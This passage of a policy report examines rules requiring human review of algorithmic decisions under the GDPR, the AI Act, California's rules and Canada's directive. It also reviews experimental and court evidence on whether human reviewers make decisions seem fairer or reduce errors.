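For the American laws, the evidence shows only a correlation with public suspicion. The insurance scandals came before the 2024 and 2025 laws, but so did the doctors' campaign and California's older statute, and any of these might have been enough. Comparing states could provide better evidence because many have considered similar bills. If suspicion of AI drives these laws, legislatures should pass them sooner where more people distrust AI, even after allowing for the influence of doctors and the example of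 neighboring states. If distrust of insurers is the real cause, legislatures should instead pass them sooner where more people complain about refused claims, whether or not a computer was involved in the refusals.

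## What do the rules require of the human?

The rules vary widely in how much they require of the human. Green sorted the 41 documents in the 2022 survey by what they expect of the person overseeing an algorithm. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stress human discretion, so whoever uses the algorithm must be free to depart from it. Seven require the human's input to be "meaningful", and Green considers these the most demanding.

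To find the documents, Green searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, and read academic work and news stories about AI regulation. Green also looked for manuals, policies and court cases about two disputed kinds of American risk score. Courts use one kind to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The other is a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that helps child welfare workers choose which reports of neglect to investigate. Green found 23 laws and bills, 8 pieces of official guidance and 10 documents about the risk scores. Green then read each document for its central principle and grouped those that shared a key word or phrase, without fixing the categories in advance.

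The counts are a poor guide to how common each approach is worldwide. Eleven of the twenty documents on solely automated decisions are the GDPR, a parallel directive on police data, and the data protection laws of eight EU member states and Britain. Ten of the fourteen documents that stress discretion are the ones about risk scores, which Green searched for specifically. The survey is more useful for showing what a legislature can require of a reviewer.

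### Discretion and the Loomis case

All ten documents about the American risk scores stress human discretion. Several come from the companies and agencies behind the tools, which faced heavy public criticism and had reason to play down the algorithm's influence. Northpointe, the developer of the COMPAS score, admitted that the score could be wrong and wrote that staff should override it where appropriate. Allegheny County defended its tool by arguing that it had few if any unintended harms because workers were willing to use their own discretion.

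Courts have accepted similar arguments. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not challenge a score whose method was a trade secret, and that the score described groups of offenders rather than him.

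The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that a judge may consider the score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must warn judges about its limits and tell them that studies have questioned whether such scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.

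This rule requires more than a signature, because the judge has to give reasons. But a judge whom the score has influenced can usually find other reasons for the same sentence. If the rule applied to the benefits office, the official could not justify refusing the woman's rent claim by citing the program. But the official could still write "income above the limit" without opening the file, and so miss the letter about back pay.

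### Article 22 and the word "solely"

A refusal of rent support clearly has effects significant enough for Article 22 of the GDPR. The office may therefore let the computer decide alone only under one of the article's three exceptions, which cover contracts, legal authorization and explicit consent. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records. The EU's Court of Justice reads the article as a prohibition, although the text describes a right "not to be subject" to these decisions, so the woman does not have to object for it to apply.

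A benefits office would normally need a law that lets it decide entirely by computer, because it has no contract with the claimant and she can hardly consent freely when she needs the money for rent. German law allows this for social benefits if nothing in the case calls for an official. The authority must also take account of relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic procedure would miss. The letter about back pay contains this kind of fact, so German law could protect the woman better than a signature would.

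An office without such a law has an easier way to avoid Article 22. It can have an official sign whatever the program recommends. On a literal reading, the decision is then no longer based "solely" on automated processing, so the article does not apply. If the office sends 600 refusals a week and the official spends ten seconds on each, signing them takes her 100 minutes a week.

The claimant may be worse off with a nominal official than with none. She can lose the safeguards that Article 22 attaches to decisions under a contract or by consent, and the right in other articles to information about the logic of the decision, because these apply only when the decision is solely automated. Green warns that rules of this type may therefore encourage organizations to add superficial oversight. Green also points out that a human usually already makes the final decision when governments use algorithms,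 especially in courts and child welfare, so the rules don't apply to many of the systems that people protest about.

### The token gesture

European regulators addressed this problem in February 2018, before the GDPR took effect. In guidance quoted by Green, their joint working party wrote that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Under this test, the official who signs 600 refusals unread does not count as oversight, so Article 22 still applies to the office's decisions. Britain has since put a similar test into statute.

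The guidance does not bind courts, but they have reached similar results. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that members of a specialist team had reviewed the cases, but the court found Uber had not shown that their part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. The burden of proof mattered because drivers, like people who receive letters from a benefits office, cannot see what a reviewer does.

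Regulators have found it easier to describe a token gesture than to say how much review is enough. Green draws three requirements from the documents that require meaningful input: the reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm's output. None of the documents defines meaningful input precisely. An official who spends ten seconds on a claim plainly fails. It is harder to judge one who spends four minutes and almost always agrees with the program, because she may be rubber-stamping or the program may almost always be right.

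### The SCHUFA judgment

Organizations can also avoid Article 22 by dividing the work, so that one calculates a score and another makes the decision. The Court of Justice dealt with this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders scores estimating how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information. When the applicant asked for details, SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions themselves.

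The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because SCHUFA would escape the rules by only preparing the decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

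After this judgment, a score can still fall under Article 22 even if a loan officer signs the decision. That depends on how much the score influences the result, although the Court did not set a threshold. SCHUFA would have a stronger argument that its scores fall outside Article 22 if lenders turned down only half the people with poor scores and could show why they accepted the rest.

The judgment applies less closely to the benefits office. If a tax authority scored every claimant and the office refused nearly everyone with a bad score, the tax authority might be making the automated decision. In the woman's case, however, a single office runs the program and signs the refusals, and there is no private contract. The Court's concern about gaps in protection would support applying Article 22 there too, but the regulators' test for token gestures covers her situation more directly.

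### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new text would have replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organizations may make them. These were largely the old exceptions, but the one for contracts was looser, so that a lender, for example, could rely on it even if a human could have made the same decision.

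AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) criticized the proposal for moving away from the general ban. A ban with three exceptions allows much the same decisions as a permission with three conditions, but courts tend to read exceptions narrowly, so the change could have affected doubtful cases.

National governments rejected part of the plan. Their first compromise appeared to drop the new structure, and EDRi welcomed this on behalf of digital rights groups in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft from June in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) again described Article 22 as a right but kept the looser reading of the contract exception. In the European Parliament, a joint committee draft largely kept an earlier version's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded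 in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

The governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that they still had to negotiate with the Parliament. In mid-November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still listed the GDPR changes as planned on its page *Digitaler Omnibus*. The original Article 22 therefore remains in force in December 2026. The contract exception matters more to banks and insurers than to a benefits office. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the June draft's explanation of it defines "solely".

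### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the human oversight provision, applies to high-risk AI systems whether they decide or only advise, and does not use the word "solely". These systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Most of the article's duties fall on the developer, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

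The developer must enable the overseer to understand what the system can and cannot do and to notice when it malfunctions. For the benefits program, that would include telling her that it does not read letters. The design must also help her remain aware of automation bias. She must be able to interpret the output correctly, so the screen might show which payments make up the claimant's income instead of only the word "refuse". In any particular case, she must be free to disregard, override or reverse the output, or not to use the system at all. She also needs a stop button or a similar way to halt the system safely.

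These duties all concern what the overseer is able to do, and each applies only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 does not require the official to open the woman's file or to approve a refusal before the office sends it. A program with clear explanations, a warning about over-reliance and a working override could comply even if the official agreed with everything it recommended. If she agreed because the office had given her no time or training, the office might be breaking Article 26, but the developer would still have met its own duties.

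Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified and confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for a second person if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can do serious harm.

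The Act may not cover the program that refused the woman's claim. It defines AI by its ability to infer how to produce an output, and a recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written by humans. A program that compares recorded income with a limit is probably outside the definition, and the income averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme probably would be too. The Act would cover a statistical model that predicted which claimants were likely to commit fraud.

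### When the high-risk duties apply

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Parliament and the governments adopted one in July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the delay took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities had taken longer than planned.

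Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for benefits, hiring and credit. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A type of system already on the market by the relevant date can stay there without meeting the requirements, and its developer can keep selling identical copies until it significantly changes the design. The original Act set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities, so a benefits office that installed its program in 2027 could have until then to comply.

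The same regulation relaxed a duty that affects reviewers. Organizations used to have to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding, because the legislators thought the stricter duty was a burden, particularly on smaller companies.

### California

California's privacy agency has written an unusually exact description of what a reviewer must do. Its rules on automated decision-making technology cover significant decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs and health care, and businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply if the technology replaces or "substantially" replaces a human, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement.

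A human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret and use the system's output, analyzes it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Someone who signs without reading does not meet this definition, so a business cannot avoid the rules by having her approve its decisions.

The consequences are milder than under Article 22, since California does not prohibit the decision. The business has to notify people in advance, explain on request how it used the technology, and generally let them opt out. It can deny the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human who considers what they submit and can overturn the decision. The opt-out requirement also has exceptions for some uses in hiring, work allocation and admissions. A business can therefore choose to review every case carefully or only those in which someone complains.

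An earlier draft would also have covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision. The agency removed this in 2025 after businesses objected, much as EU negotiators had removed "predominantly" from the GDPR. In their final form, these provisions impose no duties on a lender whose staff analyze each case properly, even if the score nearly always determines the outcome.

The rules cover larger businesses but not government agencies, so they would not help the woman at a public benefits office. They would help her if a large landlord's program had rejected her apartment application because it misread her income.

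### Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers systems that assist a federal official's judgment as well as those that replace it, so a department cannot exempt a system by having an official sign off on its decisions. Before using a system, the department fills in a questionnaire that assigns it one of four levels, based on how serious and reversible its effects are likely to be. At the two lower levels, the system can decide without a human. At the upper two, according to the 2021 version that Green quotes, the process must have "specific human intervention points" and a human must make the final decision.

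If a federal department ran the benefits office, the woman's protection would depend on the level. Losing rent support could count as a moderate, reversible harm, since the office can pay her back after an appeal. The harm could also be rated high, since her landlord may evict her before she is repaid. The department answers the questionnaire itself and saves money if the result is low.

At the upper levels, the official makes the decision, so she has all the power she needs. But the wording doesn't specify what she must read first, and Green groups the directive with documents that stress discretion rather than those that require meaningful input. An official who signed refusals without reading them might comply. The department would still have to test the system for bias, explain its decisions and tell claimants how to challenge them, however many people it hired to sign.

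### The refused claim under each rule

| | Does the rule cover the refusal? | Is an unread signature enough? | What the official must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR, Article 22** | Yes, if no human takes a real part | On a literal reading, yes; under the regulators' guidance, no | Consider all relevant data, with the authority and competence to change the result |
| **AI Act, Article 14** | Only if the program counts as AI, and not before December 2027 | The article does not require a signature | Be able to understand, interpret, override and stop the program |
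| **California's rules** | No, but they would cover a large private landlord | No | Analyze the output and other relevant information, with the authority to change the result |
| **Canada's directive** | Yes, if a federal department runs the office | At the upper levels, possibly; at the lower ones, no human has to sign | At the upper levels, make the final decision |

The woman needs somebody to read her former employer's letter. The European guidance and the Californian rules come closest to requiring this, because under both the reviewer should look at relevant information besides the program's output. But neither would help her if the official read the letter and still trusted the program's figure.

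## Does a human reviewer make people trust the decision?

In most experiments, people trust an automated decision more, or think it fairer, if they are told that a human takes part. The increase is usually modest, and even minor human involvement may be enough to produce it. In some studies, people who were told that the human's review was brief still rated the decision about as fair as one made by a human alone.

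In an online experiment in Japan, published in 2021, Naomi Aoki tested how much people trusted nursing care plans made with the help of AI. These plans set out the help that a person in long-term care will get. People trusted them more when simply told that humans were still involved in the decisions, even though this assurance did nothing to improve the plans.

A human reviewer can reassure people even when they know that the decisions are often wrong. In *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), Waldman and Martin gave each survey participant thirty short descriptions of invented cases and asked how legitimate each decision was. The decisions were about which potholes to fix, how to divide money among schools, where to send police patrols, which health services patients on American public insurance would receive, and whom to release on parole. The researchers independently varied details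 such as the source of the data, the error rate and the kind of oversight to estimate how much each one mattered.

Waldman and Martin found that algorithmic decisions seemed more legitimate when a human was involved, even when significant errors were likely. The effect was largest in parole, policing and health care, where mistakes can do far more damage than in pothole repair. They also found that errors reduced the perceived legitimacy of human decision-makers more than that of algorithms, which is hard to reconcile with the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion. Perhaps reading about an error rate affects people less than watching a model make mistakes.

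### Human judges and robot judges

Courts are the best-studied case. For *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) had 1,710 Americans read about a man who was refused a refund for a camera, bail on a drug charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The decision came from either a human or an algorithm, each described as highly competent. People rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's on a scale from 1 to 7. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, the gap was 0.58 points. The first experiment found no sign that the gap was wider for the prison sentence than for the camera refund.

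None of these stories had a human reviewing the algorithm's decision, but they included two other possible remedies. Some versions gave John a hearing, which in the algorithm's case meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. In some, anyone could follow how the decision-maker had weighed each factor. In the bail experiment, each feature raised fairness ratings by about 0.29 points, so the two together raised them roughly as much as having a human judge did. People rated an algorithm with both features as no less fair than a human judge with neither, but the same features also improved the ratings of human judges.

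Giving reasons may help too. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) studied three kinds of public decision with 4,250 participants and found that reasons made the decisions seem fairer. A benefits office that wants to reassure claimants could therefore send a letter explaining the refusal instead of hiring a reviewer.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a human reviewer, which the first robot court experiments four years earlier had lacked. In two experiments, 7,651 people evaluated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. A human made some of the decisions, an algorithm made others, and in the rest a human made the final decision after consulting the algorithm's recommendation. Human review eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions,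 even when the review was minimal. An earlier summary of this research, Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), explains that the judge conducted either a thorough or a brief review, and that "even low human involvement fully closes this gap".

The human reviewer closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. People who doubt that human judges treat them fairly may find a human reviewer less reassuring, though the experiments do not establish that this caused the difference.

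### Does a careful reviewer reassure people more?

An earlier experiment gives a somewhat different answer about effort. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked 1,598 people in the United States about three uses of predictions: deciding where police should patrol, which students a school should admit and where refugees should settle. Each person read about all three uses under one of four procedures. In the first, officials decided without a computer, and in the second, the computer decided and nobody could override it. In the other two, officials had the final say over the computer's assessment. Under one of these, they always did their own analysis as well, while under the other they usually relied on the computer and analyzed only some of the cases.

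The average fairness ratings, from 1 to 7, were:

| | All three uses | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Officials alone** | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| **Careful officials with a computer** | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| **Cursory officials with a computer** | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
| **Computer alone** | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

Careful officials with a computer scored highest overall, 0.56 points above the computer alone. Cursory officials scored only 0.20 points above it. These leads are about 0.36 and 0.13 standard deviations, assuming the standard deviation of 1.55 points used in one of the study's checks. The smaller lead was statistically significant across the three uses together, but not for policing or refugee placement separately. Even the computer alone scored above the middle of the scale, so people already found it fairly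 acceptable without the officials.

In both the 2023 and 2026 studies, a cursory reviewer seemed about as fair overall as a human deciding alone. The studies differ on whether a careful reviewer seems fairer still. This may be because the 2023 descriptions made the difference hard to miss. In them, the careful officials always did their own analysis, while the cursory ones mostly did not. If so, people value effort when it is pointed out, but a refusal letter that mentions only "a review by an officer" gives the claimant no way to compare the officer's effort with anyone else's.

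School admissions were an exception to the agreement, because people thought cursory review was clearly less fair than a decision by the admissions board alone. Policing was also unusual, because people rated officers deciding alone no higher than the computer. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that abuses such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020 had damaged trust in the police.

### Why does a human seem fairer?

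People may prefer a reviewed decision because they expect it to be more accurate. Participants in the 2023 experiment expected careful officials with a computer to be the most accurate, which partly explained why they rated them as fairer than officials working alone. But expected accuracy did not explain the low ratings of the computer alone, which participants considered less fair than officials working alone even though they thought it was about as accurate.

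The robot court experiments suggest the opposite. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 percent of the gap between human and algorithmic judges in the bail case, and beliefs about thoroughness for 27 percent. The belief that a human would better understand John's perspective accounted for 12 percent, and the belief that John had more chance to speak accounted for only 2 percent.

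It is unclear from these studies how much expected accuracy matters, because neither varied people's beliefs about it directly. Both measured those beliefs along with the fairness ratings and relied on statistical assumptions to infer which caused which. For example, people who dislike robot judges might call them inaccurate for that reason.

### Trading a human against cost and accuracy

People can easily approve of a human reviewer when they don't have to give up anything to get one. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between complete packages, so they have to weigh one feature against others. Market researchers might use this method to find out how much more people would pay for a phone with a better camera.

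Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran an experiment with 2,143 people in the United Kingdom in December 2019. Each participant compared five pairs of systems for processing work visa applications and five pairs for processing applications for residents' parking permits, and had to choose the system they preferred in each pair. Every system combined an administrator with an algorithm. Its description listed six features, including the share of the decision that the algorithm made, its accuracy, the cost of each application and whether people could appeal. The researchers set each feature at random.

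Because the features vary independently, the researchers can isolate the effect of one by comparing how often people choose systems with different versions of it. For the human's share of the decision, the calculation is:

effect = probability of choosing a system with a 75 percent human share − probability of choosing one with a 0 percent human share

Suppose people chose 54 percent of the systems in which the administrator made three-quarters of the decision and 48 percent of those in which the algorithm made all of it. The effect would be 6 percentage points. Cheap and expensive systems would be equally common in both groups, so cost could not explain the difference. (These percentages are invented.)

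People preferred more human involvement in decisions about visas and about parking permits that depended mainly on where the applicant lived. But this effect was small compared with the effects of cost and accuracy. The increase in perceived fairness was even smaller and was detectable only for visas. A larger human role also did little to make people accept a system that was inaccurate or had other unattractive features. The main exception was that people objected less to expensive parking permits in the location-based scheme if an administrator did most of the deciding.

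In another version, administrators had a lot of discretion to award parking permits according to need and caring responsibilities. People then preferred the human's share to be only 25 percent. The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* interprets this as concern about human bias. The result is surprising because people usually expect machines to miss personal circumstances such as need and caring responsibilities. The participants may have worried more that an official would favor some applicants over others.

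Despite these results, citizens may still care about having a human in the loop, because the experiment tested how much of the decision they wanted a human to make, not whether they wanted one present at all. Even when the algorithm made 100 percent of the decision, the description said that an administrator "processes the application". If a nominal reviewer provides most of the reassurance, as the court experiments suggest, every system in the experiment may already have provided it.

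The ranking of features also depends on the range the researchers chose for each. A visa application could cost £10 or £1,000, and a difference that large would matter to most people. With costs of £10 and £12, the human's share might have ranked above cost.

### A doctor with AI, or just a doctor

The clearest evidence against the reassurance effect comes from studies of medical advice. In 2024 Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde published two experiments in which a total of 2,280 people read identical answers to patients' questions, labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor working with AI. Participants rated the answers labelled as from a doctor working with AI as less reliable and less empathetic than those labelled as from a doctor alone, and they were less willing to follow them.

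This result conflicts with the 2019 experiments on medical care, in which resistance disappeared when the AI only advised a doctor. The label may partly explain the conflict. Someone who reads that an answer came from a doctor and an AI can't tell who did what, and may suspect the doctor of passing on a machine's reply.

Trust also depends on what people compare the procedure with. A human-in-the-loop rule adds a human to a program, whereas the combined label suggested that a doctor had added a program to her own work. Adding an official may increase trust in a benefits office that already decides by computer, but where officials have always decided claims, news that they now use a program could reduce trust, even though they still make every decision. Claimants at the two offices could feel quite differently about identical procedures.

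### How much control do people want?

In their 2018 experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues also tested how much people needed to be able to adjust an imperfect algorithm before they would accept it. In one experiment, participants forecast students' scores on a standardized math test and could choose to have their bonus based on a statistical model's forecasts instead of their own. Just under half chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about 70 percent when they could adjust them. The share was almost the same whether they could move a forecast by up to 10 percentile points or by only 2, so they apparently wanted some control but did not need much.

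A claimant cannot adjust the program's output, so her best chance of control is an appeal, and people seem to want a human to hear it. In 2023 Henrietta Lyons, Tim Miller and Eduardo Velloso examined this preference together with people's desire for control, and reported that people would rather have a human than an algorithm review an algorithmic decision. The woman with the back pay might reasonably think she could explain her case to a person, whereas a second program could ignore the letter as the first did. People in the British conjoint experiment also preferred systems that allowed appeals.

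*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, found that submissions on AI policy stressed the need for human review. Few of them discussed whether existing ways of challenging decisions, including human review, would suit algorithmic ones. These procedures were meant to catch human errors and biases, and a reviewer who is good at spotting a colleague's mistakes may not know what to look for in a program.

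People also care which part of the work the algorithm does. Barysė and Sarel asked about algorithms at four stages of a court case: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. Respondents generally thought algorithms were fairer for gathering information than for the other stages. In three British studies described in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence*, people preferred AI to advise human decision-makers rather than decide by itself. A benefits office could appear to satisfy this preference by calling the program's output a recommendation, even if officials always followed it.

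The 2023 and 2026 experiments compared careful and cursory reviewers, but in both studies the reviewer always had the final say. Participants may have accepted a brief review because they assumed that the reviewer would step in if something looked wrong. They might feel differently about the Polish employment advisers whose managers forbade them to overrule the program, or about an official who had agreed with the program in all of her last 600 cases. A better test would tell people how long the reviewer spends on each case, whether she may overrule the program and how often she has done so, and would vary each of these separately.

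### Imagined cases and real refusals

Most of these experiments measured how people reacted to short, invented cases, so no participant lost a home or a job. In the robot court stories, the person who lost was a character named John Smith. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach described procedures without giving the result of any particular case. A real claimant usually starts thinking about the procedure after she has read the refusal. She may be more suspicious of a reviewer who has just agreed to refuse her help with rent, or more eager to speak to one.

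Some evidence suggests that vignettes predict what people do. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a 2015 study by Jens Hainmueller and colleagues, which compared survey answers with Swiss voters' decisions on real citizenship applications. The answers matched the votes very closely, especially when survey participants had to compare applicants. But the voters were judging strangers, much as survey participants do, so the study provides little evidence about how applicants felt when voters turned them down.

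Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked participants whether they would want a procedure for themselves and for the public. The answers hardly differed. This slightly supports applying the results to claimants, but the participants only imagined being applicants, while a real claimant may need the money for rent.

Participants also get clearer information than most claimants do. They read a few plain sentences about the procedure and answered questions about it immediately. Even so, about a fifth of the participants in the larger robot court experiment could not recall whether John had been given a hearing. A claimant who has just learned she will not get her rent money could easily miss a line about human review at the bottom of the letter.

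The samples may differ from the people these decisions affect most. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach recruited participants from a website where people do small tasks for pay. Sixty-three percent were men, and more than three-quarters had a college or professional degree. People who work on such a site are probably more comfortable with computers than the average person claiming help with rent. The British conjoint experiment and both original robot court experiments also took place before ChatGPT appeared, so their data is old for this subject.

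Finally, fairness ratings don't show what claimants will do. A claimant who rates a procedure 0.2 points higher may still appeal, and if she doesn't, she may have given up rather than been convinced. A benefits office with a real human reviewer could learn more by randomly choosing which refusal letters describe the review and comparing how many people appeal, how many appeals succeed and how many claimants apply again the next time they qualify. It would also have to check a sample of the refusals that nobody appealed, to find out whether describing the review had led people to accept mistakes.

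## Does a human reviewer reduce errors and unfair decisions?

A human reviewer protects claimants only if she corrects more mistakes than she adds. This means (1 − *p*) × *c* must be greater than *p* × *s*, where *p* is the program's accuracy, *c* is the share of its errors that she corrects, and *s* is the share of its correct decisions that she overturns.

For 1,000 benefit claims and a reviewer who catches half of the program's errors, the results are:

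| Program's accuracy | Correct outputs she overturns | Errors without her | Errors with her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 100 | 95 (50 missed, 45 new) |
| 90% | 10% | 100 | 140 (50 missed, 90 new) |
| 98% | 5% | 20 | 59 (10 missed, 49 new) |

The officials in the first and last rows are equally careful, but the one in the last row nearly triples the number of errors because the more accurate program makes so few for her to correct. To reduce errors, an official must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one when the program is 90 percent accurate, and more than 49 times as likely when it is 98 percent accurate.

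This count weights all errors equally. Suppose that all 1,000 claims are refusals waiting for a signature, and that the official is the one in the second row. She corrects 50 wrongful refusals and approves 90 people who don't qualify. Her review does more good than harm if a wrongful refusal is more than 1.8 times as bad as a wrongful payment, and many people would say it is. In the last row, she corrects 10 wrongful refusals and makes 49 wrongful payments, so a wrongful refusal would have to be more than 4.9 times as bad.

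The formula treats *c* and *s* as fixed, but they probably aren't. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Reading a claim is a different task, but if officials also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, a more accurate program would lower *c* as well. But the formula also ignores what an office can learn from its reviewers. An official who sees the program misread the same kind of payslip every week can get the program changed, which prevents errors in claims she never sees.

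### Humans and AI together

Most experiments measure how well a human and an AI system perform together, without separating *c* from *s*. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. All of them measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two combined, and the human made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the combinations. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than the human alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone.

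When the human was better than the AI at the task, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was better, adding the human made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments that used the same interface and an AI that was 73 percent accurate in each task. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People who identified birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. The results may differ because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

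Laws that require human review are most likely to make results worse when a program is more accurate than the staff, which is also when an agency has the best reason to adopt it. But agencies also buy programs to save money. If the benefits program is less accurate than the officials it replaced, requiring an official to review its output could prevent many errors.

The right comparison also depends on what the office would do without the rule. The experiments suggest that giving a program to officials who would otherwise decide claims unaided helps, but that adding an official to a program that would otherwise decide alone often does not. Individual results varied widely around these averages, and many participants were students or people paid to do small online tasks, with no training in the work.

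### Judges who overrule risk scores

American courts provide evidence about real decisions. Judges who set bail often see a score that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, but they can depart from it. Kentucky's score, reproduced in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), added up points for twelve yes-or-no questions. A pending case counted for 7 points, and most other factors for 1 or 2.

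In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Full compliance would have raised these defendants' release rate by 37 percentage points, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), but the rate rose by only 4.

The recommendation still influenced judges' bail decisions. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases on either side of the cut-off for high risk, before and after the change. Judges could already see each defendant's risk level, so Albright could estimate the effect of the recommendation separately from that of the prediction. It made judges 30 to 40 percent more likely to set bail without money in borderline cases. (This is a different measure from release, because some defendants pay and go home.)

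Albright suggests that a judge who follows the state's recommendation to release someone takes less of the blame if that person commits a crime. McKay explains that without such advice, judges have a reason to be harsh, because nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have come to court.

An official in the benefits office could face similar incentives. If she overrules a refusal and the claimant turns out to be a fraud, her manager will ask why she ignored the program, whereas a wrongful refusal may never come to light. She may therefore leave some of the errors she notices uncorrected.

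In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied a tool meant to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders in Virginia out of jail and prison. Judges diverted fewer than half of the people it recommended for diversion, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also departed from the risk scores by being systematically lenient with young defendants, whose scores were high because young people reoffend more often.

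That leniency toward young defendants was a mistake if the only aim was to prevent crime, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. In the journal version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimated that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but increased sentences for the young. The error formula can't be used to determine whether the judges were right, because it requires everyone to agree on what a correct decision is.

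Bail is a better test of accuracy because the law gives judges the narrower aim of releasing most defendants while preventing missed court dates and new crimes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate if the algorithm had released the same share, so that a judge would not look less skilled just for being more lenient. They could not observe what jailed defendants would have done, so they estimated it by comparing judges who released different shares of similar defendants.

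The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The successful judges were similar to the rest in experience and politics, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and in similar-looking cases, so Angelova and colleagues think they made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious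 violent crime while on release.

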